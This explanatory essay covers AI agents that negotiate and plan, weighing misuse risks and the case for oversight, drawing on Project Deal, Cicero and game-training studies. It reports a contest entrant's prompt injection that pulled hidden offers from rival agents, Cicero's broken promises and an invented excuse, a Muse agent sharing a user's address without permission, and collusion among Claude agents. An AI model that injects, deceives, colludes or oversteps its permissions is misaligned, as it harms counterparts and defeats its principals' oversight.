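# Strategic reasoning in AI agents for negotiation, persuasion and planning: misuse risks and the case for oversight

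## What strategic reasoning is and why its unsupervised use raises concern

Strategic reasoning is choosing what to do based on what other decision-makers are likely to do. People do it when they haggle, plead a case or plan around a rival. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of it for them. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston who discovered that Muse, an AI agent Meta launched in September 2026, could make phone calls. He used it to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, saving about $500 a year in total.

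That second call illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. An *agent*, here Muse, is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending offers or making purchases, towards a goal someone gave it. The *principal*, here Lindsey, is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *counterpart* is whoever answered for the subscription company, a clerk or quite possibly another machine. The *mandate* is the set of goals, limits and permissions that the principal gives the agent, such as getting the fee down without signing up for two years. Each side also has a *reservation price*, the worst price it would still accept. For Lindsey that is the highest fee he would pay before cancelling, and for the company it is the lowest fee it would take rather than lose him. Neither side normally tells the other its reservation price, and much of the skill in bargaining lies in working out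 the other side's figure while hiding one's own.

### Who gets the $30

NPR gives no prices for the call, so take invented ones. A buyer will pay up to $80 for a second-hand lamp, and the seller will take $50. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. At a price p the buyer gains 80 − p and the seller gains p − 50, and the two gains add up to $30 whatever p is. At $65 each side gets $15. If the seller works out that the buyer would go to $80, the seller can hold at $78 and keep $28 of the $30. If the buyer finds out about the $50, the lamp may go for $52, and the $28 is the buyer's. Skill here mostly moves money from one side to the other. It can also destroy some: two hard bargainers who misjudge each other's limits may fail to trade at all, and then nobody gets any of the $30. (Deals over several things at once, price and delivery date for instance, leave more room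 for both to gain, since each side can give way on what it minds least.)

In game theory, the mathematics of such situations, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose the buyer and the seller each write a price on a slip of paper, and the sale goes through at the midpoint if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. If both write $70, they are in equilibrium, because either one would lose the sale by holding out for a better price and get a worse price by conceding. The same argument applies to every price from $50 to $80. A standoff in which the buyer writes $40 and the seller writes $90 is also an equilibrium. The concept therefore does not determine how the $30 is divided. That depends on what each side believes about the other, and a skilled bargainer tries to influence those beliefs.

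An agent can also trick its counterpart into revealing its best offer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a contest of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one successful entrant sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent treats text inserted into its input as an instruction. In the lamp example, this is like reading the other slip of paper before filling in one's own.

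Strategic reasoning is easy to confuse with fluency. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes how Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI agent running a small shop in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish. The agent could evidently hold a conversation, but it made too little allowance for what its customers stood to gain from what they told it.

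Strategic reasoning also differs from general knowledge. CarEdge, an American company that sells a car-haggling agent, has given its system six years of prices from hundreds of thousands of sales, according to *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down* (Smith, 2025). Those prices show what a Honda usually sells for, but not what a particular dealer will accept on a given day or how that dealer will interpret a low first offer. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in the laboratory, where a model that did well on famous games mostly failed when the games were presented as anonymous tables of numbers.

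### Where agents bargain now

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) adds that the terms are binding, that no human team could handle the volume, and that company rules on what the agents may do lag behind their use. The article draws on MIT Sloan's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

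Car sales are at an earlier stage. CDG News' *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026) describes how Chris Hudson, the general manager of a Subaru dealership, had a CarEdge agent negotiate with his own sales staff without telling them. Two salespeople dealt with it for four hours, and neither realised that it was a machine. Hudson then built an agent for the dealership and had the two agents negotiate a sale, which he believes was the first of its kind. He also estimates that such sales make up about half a percent of the car market, but this is best treated as a guess because it is hard to reconcile with his being the first to make one.

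Consumer use is larger but involves less bargaining. Meta says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half, and that shopping is the most common use. But shopping includes a lot of price-watching and searching with no counterpart, and NPR reports that shoppers' trust in agents drops sharply at checkout. Sellers are also divided. Amazon blocks outside agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), while other retailers set different limits.

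INSEAD, a business school, has described fully automated bargaining as limited to small, repetitive deals with few issues, which would exclude even the purchase of a new Subaru.

### The concern, and three routes to harm

Nie and colleagues warn that harm is possible if stronger strategic agents are "used in automated negotiation, persuasion, or planning settings without oversight". They do not argue for this claim, and their experiments use tables of numbers and involve no people, but the three settings they name cover the subject well. In negotiation, an agent predicts what the counterpart will accept. In persuasion, it predicts how a listener will respond to what it says next, and the listener's belief or decision is at stake. In planning, it chooses a series of moves, allowing for how others will react along the way.

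*Human oversight* means arrangements by which a person can understand, approve, correct or stop what an agent does, and an agent can be subject to more or less of it. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* sorts AI bargaining by who closes the deal. Under assistance, the AI helps a human negotiator to prepare. Under semi-automation, the agent closes only after a final consultation with a person, and under automation it closes without one. Lindsey used Muse for assistance when it found that a pair of shirts he had bought for about $70 had since gone on sale. Muse suggested wording for a complaint, which he sent himself, and he got $54.11 back. The telephone call was more automated, though NPR does not report whether he approved the new fee before Muse agreed to it.

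The most obvious source of harm is deliberate *misuse*, meaning use of a system by someone who intends, or knowingly accepts, harm to others. Unlike the seller who holds out for $78, a seller who plants false instructions to extract secrets from a customer's agent is misusing the system. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in October 2025, thought it highly likely that criminals or states would attack dealings between agents in this way. INSEAD Knowledge also lists agents built to exploit cooperative counterparts, and large clients who impose their choice of agent on smaller firms. Better instructions from the principal can't solve the problem, because the principal is the one who intends or accepts the harm. The remaining remedies are to restrict access to such systems and to use the law.

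In careless delegation, the principal means no harm but gives a loose mandate or never looks at the results. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions such as purchases, so either an address did not count as sensitive or the check failed. The newsroom shop is another example. A tighter mandate and an approval step would help in such cases, and the principal has good reason to want both, especially now that banks have begun to make customers bear the risk. Wells Fargo's terms now make customers who give their login to an AI agent solely responsible for whatever it does.

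Agents can also cause harm that no one intended and no single principal could have prevented, because their reactions to one another can do damage even when each keeps to its mandate. A SIPRI essay gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when high-frequency trading programs set each other off and contributed to a 15-minute collapse in the American stock market, at a cost the essay puts at about $1 trillion. Those programs were not language models, so the crash is evidence about speed and interaction more than about clever bargaining. The essay also describes a hypothetical case in which two states deploy today's agents for cyber attack and cyber defence, each agent learns that aggression works, and the exchange escalates because no person steps in. As a remedy, it proposes testing agents from different companies against each other in a neutral setting, which no framework required developers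 to do when the essay was written.

Carelessness can turn into misuse within a single case. A company whose sales agent misleads customers may at first have only been careless, but it commits misuse if it finds out and leaves the agent running, because it then knowingly accepts the harm.

### What is lost with the person

The first concern is scale, because it multiplies the effect of every other problem. The winning agent in the MIT contest prepared from scratch before each of nearly 400 negotiations, analysing its role, weighing the issues and setting its walk-away point, which human negotiators cannot realistically do. CDG News reports that CarEdge's agent had taken part in more than 100,000 negotiations with people by May 2026. A person's bad bargaining habit harms one household or one firm, but if an agent gives away, or wrongly takes, $10 per deal, the total over 100,000 deals is $1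 million, and no individual deal looks strange.

Speed makes this harder to catch. Two agents can exchange a dozen offers before anyone has read the first, so by the time a person reviews the record, the contract may already be binding. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that leaving the final decision to a human may stop others from exploiting an agent's weaknesses, but makes the process less efficient. That loss of efficiency gives people who use these agents a continuing reason to remove the human.

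A person who negotiates directly may also notice when the other side is doing suspiciously well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace in which agents made every trade without human sign-off, people with weaker models got worse terms and did not notice. Access to agents is already uneven. NPR reports options ranging from the free version of Muse to a $100 subscription that includes OpenAI's agent, Dots, although a higher price does not prove that an agent bargains better.

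Human staff can also refuse to deceive people. If a firm asks its staff to mislead ten thousand customers by telephone, some will balk, warn a customer or talk to a reporter. Hudson said of the agent that fooled his sales team, "There's no emotion, there's no heart; it's all parameters with the agent." That slightly overstates the difference, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and agents in the MIT contest routinely walked away from an entrant whose creator had told it to be ruthless. But the contest did not test whether agents would defy their own principals, which is much harder than walking away from an unpleasant counterpart.

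### The case for letting agents bargain

Most people negotiate poorly because they get little practice. They buy a car every three to five years, from someone who sells cars every day. CarEdge charges $40 for a month's use of its agent, and Smith quotes its chief executive as saying that the agent saves buyers over $1,000 and about five hours on average. 6abc's *AI agent helps negotiate car deals, saving buyers time and money* describes one deal in more detail. The dealer quoted $37,356.68, the agent countered with $35,195, and they settled at $35,800. (Smith reports what looks like the same deal closing at $35,600.) The dealer moved almost three quarters of the way to the agent's figure. We can't tell whether that was a good result without knowing the lowest price the dealer would have accepted, and the saving is measured from a first quote that the buyer might have beaten alone. Still,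 even a tenth of the average saving the company claims would more than cover the fee.

Schrager (2026) goes further in *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping*, arguing that sellers already use AI to set prices as high as they can, so a shopper who declines an agent on principle faces the seller's AI alone. She concedes that an agent may not act in its user's interests, but answers that the user can switch to another. Switching offers limited protection, because people switch when they notice a problem, and the people in Anthropic's marketplace did not notice one. Schrager also expects competing agents to bid up the price of scarce goods. Where both sides have equally good agents, the $30 may well end up roughly where it would have without them, less the fees. The lasting gains would then be the hours saved and the sales that would not otherwise have happened.

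Agents might even make some oversight easier. People seldom record their negotiations, according to INSEAD Knowledge, but an agent can leave a complete transcript for someone to audit.

People can delegate negotiation to an agent and still oversee the result. A car buyer can let an agent haggle for a week and still check the final price before signing, which takes a minute and gives up almost none of the benefit. But for a company with thousands of small supplier contracts, approving each one by hand would remove much of the reason for automating them. The main disagreement is over deals like these, which are too small to be worth anyone's attention individually but are worth a great deal together.

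## How language models are trained and tested to reason strategically

Bargains seldom have a right answer against which to mark a model. Two-player zero-sum games do. Whatever one player wins in such a game the other loses, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player has a best way to play. Nie and colleagues built their tests from the simplest kind, a table of numbers. One player picks a row while the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number where the two meet. (If it is negative, the row player pays.) Here is a small one:

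| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

The 3 looks tempting, but a row player who always goes for it will soon face an opponent who always picks Column 2 and collects 1. Predictable play loses, so each player has to choose at random, with carefully set odds. Write A for the table, p for the row player's probabilities and q for the column player's. *Exploitability* is how much the two players could gain in total by best responding to each other's current odds:

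exploitability = max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pᵀA)_j

The first term is the highest average payoff the row player could get against q. The second is the lowest average payoff the column player could force on a row player who uses p.

Suppose both players toss a fair coin to choose their moves. Row 1 then averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and Row 2 averages (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so the first term is 1. The columns also average 1 and 0. The column player wants the lower number, so the second term is 0. Exploitability is 1 − 0 = 1.

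If each player uses the first action a third of the time, the row player earns an average of 1/3 from either row, and the column player loses an average of 1/3 with either column. Exploitability is therefore 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is the Nash equilibrium. The row player tries for the payoff of 3 less than half the time because the column player has good reason to avoid it. Seeing this requires thinking about the opponent's incentives as well as one's own.

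To compare games with different stakes, Nie and colleagues divide exploitability by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. The gap here is 4, so coin-tossing scores 1/8, or 0.125. They count a game as solved when the score is below 0.10, so coin-tossing narrowly fails.

### Copying answers or chasing a score

Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in two ways. Both used only 2×2 and 3×3 tables, with a new random table at every step so that there was nothing to memorise.

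The first method was imitation. Linear programming, a standard mathematical technique, finds the equilibrium probabilities for each table, and the model is trained to write them out.

The second method, *reinforcement learning*, trains the model without showing it correct answers. The model proposes eight answers for each table, a program scores each one as 1 minus its exploitability, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The method requires only an outcome that a program can score, such as exploitability, a sale price or a listener's change of mind.

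There was a mathematical reason to expect the second method to cope better with unfamiliar payoffs. If each payoff in a table changes by at most a small amount, the exploitability of a given pair of strategies changes by at most twice that amount, but the solver's answer can change abruptly. In a coin-matching game, for example, the answer stays at 50–50 as the stakes shrink towards zero. At exactly zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a typical solver returns "always heads".

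One training run seemed to support this. On 8×8 tables with payoffs drawn from a bell curve, the reward-trained model solved 83% and the imitation-trained model solved 50%. When Nie and colleagues repeated the test with three training runs of each method, the reward-trained model solved 36% and the imitation-trained model solved 49%.

### What the small model learned

The figures below are percentages of anonymous tables solved, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

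| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| "Least bad worst case" rule | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Imitation, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Imitation, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Reward, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| Reward, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |

The rule in the second line needs no learning, since each player just picks the single action whose worst outcome is least bad. It scores twice as high as the untrained model on 2×2 tables. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its 2×2 score from 34% to 10%, which suggests that it was matching templates.

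Part of the failure may be due to formatting, though. Nie and colleagues required a bare list of probabilities in a fixed layout, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid list only 8% of the time, which is weak evidence about whether it could have solved the games.

Training clearly helped, including on game sizes the model had never seen. The reward method's results varied widely, with its three runs solving 58%, 40% and 14% of the 5×5 games.

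The headline figures of 61% and 37% use best-of-four scoring. The model answers each game four times, with some randomness, and a program computes the exploitability of each answer and keeps the best. First-answer scores are lower. If the four attempts failed independently, a 33% chance of success on each would give about 80% for the best of four. The actual figure is 61%, which means the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same games. Best-of-four scoring shows what the model can sometimes produce, but it is a poor guide to real use, where nobody can grade four opening offers against a counterpart's hidden payoffs before sending one.

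Even the trained models did very poorly at 12×12, where the imitator solved about 1% of ordinary tables. The success rate was still 83% on 3×3 games padded with irrelevant text to the same length, so prompt length does not explain the failure. Nie and colleagues also embedded 3×3 games in 12×12 tables by adding rows and columns that no sensible player would choose. The imitator solved 95% of these, but only 6% when the added rows and columns were random and therefore changed the game.

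So the model had learned to discard bad options and solve the small game that remained, but it couldn't handle a dozen options that were all worth considering. Training on somewhat larger games raised the 7×7 score to 62% but left the model unable to write a valid 12-number answer. With written-out working added, 93% of its answers to 12×12 games were valid, but it solved only 4% of the games.

Most of the tests used 50 games per size, which leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, and almost all the results come from one 9-billion-parameter model. Nie and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They published the game generator but not the trained models.

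### Learning by playing oneself

Most real situations have no solver for a model to copy. In *self-play*, the model instead plays every side of a game and is rewarded based on the result, so its opponent improves as it does.

Nie and colleagues prove that a model learns nothing from playing against itself if a single answer serves as both the row player's move and the column player's. The answer's two rewards are equal and opposite, so the two updates cancel exactly. Working systems generate each player's moves separately and evaluate them separately.

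*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model half the size of the one in the matrix study, on noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game called Kuhn poker, and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players give each other hints about cards they can't see for themselves. The training program credited each move with the rewards that came after it, and compared a first player's results only with those of other first players, since going first is often an advantage. In later tests on harder games of the same kinds, the model's returns improved by 28.7% in Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi.

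The benefits outside games were smaller. When several copies of the model worked on a problem together, average scores on mathematics and science tests rose by 3.5%. A single copy working alone gained about two points on average but lost more than four on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

*Stratagem* (2026) offers one explanation for limited transfer. A model that learns only from wins and losses may pick up rules such as "King beats Queen", which are no use elsewhere. It proposes rewarding games in which the model's reasoning looks general.

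Another solution is to train models on more games. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to invent rules and another to write the code, inside a fixed template that controls scoring and hidden information. A third model, from a different developer, coded the same rules independently, and a game was dropped if the two versions gave different outcomes. This produced 26 new games, which were added to three existing ones. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained first to copy a larger model's play and then by playing against itself. Its average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5 with copying and to 64.9 with self-play, so most of the gain came from copying. For the same number of recorded games, going from 4 kinds of game to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

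The 13 tests cover mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects, and none involves dealing with another party. One of the game templates is a negotiation over resources, but it ends with a winner and a loser, whereas both sides could gain from the sale of the $80 lamp.

That difference limits self-play. In a two-player zero-sum game, some self-play methods converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, even if it looks strange to people. When players can help each other, strangeness matters a great deal, because an agent trained only by playing with itself may develop habits that no human ally understands or trusts.

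### Cicero

Meta ran into this problem with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises of support, and then move at the same time. An agent trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly with several human players, even without conversation. Meta responded in 2022 with Cicero. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes it as two systems joined together.

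Cicero combined a dialogue model with a planner. The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and had learned from nearly 13 million messages between human players. The planner predicted everyone's moves and chose Cicero's. It gave the dialogue model an *intent*, a list of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. Given an intent to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, for example, the dialogue model would write a message asking Italy for support there. The planner recomputed the intents whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

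To predict a player, the planner assumed that the player was maximising

expected value − λ × (distance from typical human play)

where "typical human play" took account of the conversation so far. With a large λ the forecast is an ordinary person who does what the messages suggest. With a small λ it is a cold optimiser. Cicero used a smaller λ for its own final move than for its forecasts of others, so its own words bound it less than it expected other people's words to bind them.

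Filters then discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent, or would lower Cicero's expected result, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available score against their 12.4% and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The organisers did not tell players when a game included an AI, and no in-game message indicated that anyone had noticed. Negotiation rounds lasted five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide the agent's mistakes.

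They also describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and its design partly supports this. Cicero based its messages on the moves it actually planned for the current turn. Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the plan.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, disputes the description with examples from the games. Playing as France, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. Playing as Austria, it agreed not to attack Russia and later did. When a player asked where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

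Cicero could have attacked Russia even if its message was honest when they made the agreement, because it replanned constantly and nothing in its design made it keep a promise once it found a better move. That honesty would not have helped the player it attacked. Its claim about a girlfriend was false, and the intents could not have prevented it because they governed only talk about moves. The France case is the most damaging because it violates the one kind of honesty the design was supposed to ensure. Still, these examples can't show how often Cicero deceived people, so they can't settle whether it was "largely" honest. The safest conclusion is that Cicero usually told people its current plan, which is a much weaker property than being trustworthy.

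In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later ran two dozen more games, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people on the board but had difficulty with both deception and persuasion, which suggests that it did not win through deceit.

Playing Diplomacy no longer requires a specialized system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that general-purpose models with 24 billion parameters can play complete games, including the negotiation, for about $1 per game. However, finishing a game is easier than beating a league of human players.

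### What current models can do

The small model in the matrix study is a poor guide to the systems that companies now deploy. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new betting games with hidden cards, peeking, auctions and side bets, so that no model could have seen them in training. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. The researchers could compute perfect play for 27 of the 50 games, and they tested ten models against it. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a move that could not be improved on against the perfect opponent in 99.1% of its decisions. The largest games were too big to solve, so nobody knows how close to perfect it plays in those.

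A model that fails on 2×2 tables is far from being able to read the rules of an unfamiliar game and then play it at equilibrium standard. An agent that can run code can solve a 12×12 table by calling the same kind of solver that Nie and colleagues used for their answer key.

A model can break even against perfect play and still be predictable enough to exploit. In the small table at the start, both rows earn 1/3 against a column player at equilibrium, so a row player who always picks Row 2 scores no worse for it. But a column player who notices the habit can switch to Column 1, which cuts the row player's earnings from 1/3 to −1. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the strongest models almost always repeat the same answer in the same position, although in their games an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this.

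Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested directly for this weakness in six smaller current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4. They played a two-by-two game in which raising a player's own prize for one action should leave that player's odds of choosing it at 50–50. When the prize was eight times the base amount, the models chose that action at least 95% of the time, similar to the 96% of people who chose it in an earlier experiment. In all 48 transcripts that Foster sampled from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and, in one of the two roles, Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium odds but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that it should be tossing a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

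A random number tool fixed the problem for Haiku and Luna, which used it in most decisions. The other four models either didn't use it when their own prize was high or used it badly, and an informed opponent could still earn 4 to 14% more against them than at equilibrium. If a company runs thousands of copies of one model, a competitor who learns the habit from one copy may be able to exploit it in all of them.

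### From games to bargaining

The matrix study cannot show that skill at such games carries over to real bargaining. Its tables display every payoff, while a bargainer has to guess the other side's reservation price, and finding an equilibrium does not determine how the two sides split the lamp's $30. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a bargaining agent must hold to its price limits through many rounds of pressure, make offers that earn it a good share, and reach a deal whenever one is possible. Zero-sum games mainly exercise the second skill. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) adds that classical models of bargaining leave out reasoning in ordinary language and the many issues of a real deal.

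The best evidence for a link comes from Shadarevian and colleagues, who built six further games, including a market and a contract negotiation, and had ten models play them. The models' ranking in the betting games correlated with their ranking in each new game at between 0.66 and 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. General ability doesn't seem to explain this. After allowing for the models' places on LMArena, a popular chatbot leaderboard, the correlation across the six games together was still 0.90, although with only ten models the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.34.

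*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that models with better general test scores usually negotiated better deals, with exceptions. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication study, found that models' results varied inconsistently from one negotiation game to the next. A good result in a single simulated negotiation is therefore weak evidence about performance in any other.

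Equilibrium play can also be the wrong skill. In one of the betting games, GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that it should bluff some of the time, but it then bluffed against Llama 3.3, a weak model that called every bet, and lost six chips each time. A bargainer earns money by reading the particular counterpart. The frontier models used such knowledge well when they had it, and telling players their opponent's exact strategy gained them about 0.7 chips a game. But in single deals against unfamiliar opponents, reasoning about the opponent did not yet improve their results.

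Language models can get better at negotiating by training on negotiation. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four Gemma 4 models to act as sellers in contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward was the value of the final contract to the seller, with a penalty for no deal. They then tested the sellers against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On a scale where 1 is the seller's ideal contract, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.525 before training and 0.601 after. The two frontier models scored 0.515 and 0.504 as sellers. A model small enough to run on a company's own hardware can therefore outperform much larger ones at this task, though it was already about level with them before training.

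Before training, the sellers rarely named terms in their first message. Afterwards, the two largest models usually opened with about six terms, heavily in their own favour, and conceded from there. Tabacof and Joglekar can't say whether this change caused the gain, but human negotiators know the technique well.

Even here, it is doubtful how well the skill transfers to new fields. In used-car sales, which the training did not cover, only two of eight trained sellers did measurably better than their untrained versions, though the sample was smaller. One seller trained with a more aggressive setting improved mainly against the buyer from the same developer as its practice partners. All the buyers were language models with nothing of their own at stake. *PieArena* (2026) is closer to the kind of test that could settle the question. It gives agents cases from MBA negotiation courses and compares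 their performance with data from people.

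## How stronger agents win better terms in negotiation

Most tests of bargaining agents use imaginary goods, so nobody loses money when an agent does badly. In Project Deal, Anthropic had agents trade things its employees owned. An agent in such a market can do harm by getting its principal a worse price than a better agent would, by agreeing to something the principal had ruled out, or by deceiving the counterpart. Project Deal provides evidence mainly about the first of these harms.

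In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 trading budget, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for what they had earned and spent. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software picked agents at random to take a turn, in which they could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Agents did not consult the people they represented, even to confirm a sale, and those people could not step in. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

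Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one's deals would be honored. After they had filled in a survey, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus ones, and people met to hand over what their agents had sold. That market produced 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The comparison between models comes from the two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands, so no employee lost money to a colleague's better agent.

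### What the stronger model was worth

In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus was selling them, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Opus also got higher prices. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, with Opus selling in one and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. One of the larger gaps was for a lab-grown ruby. Haiku asked $40, and a buyer bargained it down to $35. Opus asked $60, attracted several interested buyers, and sold it for $65. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was, with agents representing the same two people both times. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference.

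Anthropic then estimated the effect on each side separately, using all 782 deals from the four markets and controlling for the item sold. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. For an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents, those estimates imply the following prices.

| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku sells** | $20.00 | $17.55 |
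| **Opus sells** | $22.68 | $20.23 |

The two advantages almost cancel, so prices would barely change if everyone moved from Haiku to Opus. This assumes that the two effects simply add together, which Anthropic did not check by running an all-Haiku market. It also assumes that the agents compete, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among Claude agents, which could raise prices for every buyer in a market like this one.

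The average gains of $2.68 and $2.45 are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. They are about a fifth of the median price of $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison for an average gain. Anthropic's significance tests imply that either gain could plausibly be 50 cents or less, or as much as four or five dollars. Because agents found their own trading partners, some of the advantage may come from spotting keener buyers or better bargains. Anthropic acknowledges that the gains could therefore overstate the effect of bargaining skill, although a principal would presumably welcome either source of advantage.

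The raw averages are less reliable. Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when they sold to other Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

In the real market, the average person sold between two and three items and bought about as many. At that rate, switching from Haiku to Opus would be worth about $14 per person over the whole experiment, not counting the value of any extra deals.

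### Why the losers did not notice

In Anthropic's survey, people showed little sign of knowing when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. These averages are limited evidence, because ratings of deals as unfair to the buyer and as unfair to the seller can cancel out.

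The survey also asked people to rank their overall results from the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the usual test would have detected a difference only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly higher for Opus, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, but this too was within the range of chance. Some participants may therefore have faintly sensed the difference, but the survey was too small to detect this.

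Anthropic did not design the experiment to explain why people missed it. One possible reason is that people in a negotiation judge a deal by what they know, which is mostly their own limit. If the owner of the ruby would have accepted $30, $35 looks like a success, and nothing in the conversation with that buyer shows that someone else would have paid $65.

Participants had more to go on than an ordinary customer would, since the survey showed them the results of all four markets. But each market left them with a different bundle of purchases and sales, and a difference of a couple of dollars in the price of a book is hard to notice when one bundle includes a snowboard and another doesn't. Outside an experiment, customers have no second market to compare with, so a person with a weak agent may never find out that it is weak unless someone tests and certifies agents.

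### Asking an agent to be tough

People might hope to make up for a weaker model by giving it firmer instructions. One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that would be "nice and not a haggler", while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for an aggressive agent.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold. However, they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after Anthropic adjusted for this, the gain fell to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers had no measurable savings. The agents did follow their instructions, at least on style. An employee named Rowan asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act while selling a toy dog and haggling over the bicycle.

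Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform. The MIT contest, in which entrants competed by writing prompts, also suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. Warm agents did better there on every main measure. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share, but the longer conversations associated with dominance more often ended without a deal. Some entrants also gained by concealing information or using prompt injection.

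These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish instructions that set an agent's tone from instructions that give it a procedure. A request to be aggressive, made in a ten-minute chat, sets a tone, while a contest entry can spell out a whole procedure, like the winner's preparation for each negotiation. Most people who delegate a purchase to an agent will write something closer to the request to be aggressive.

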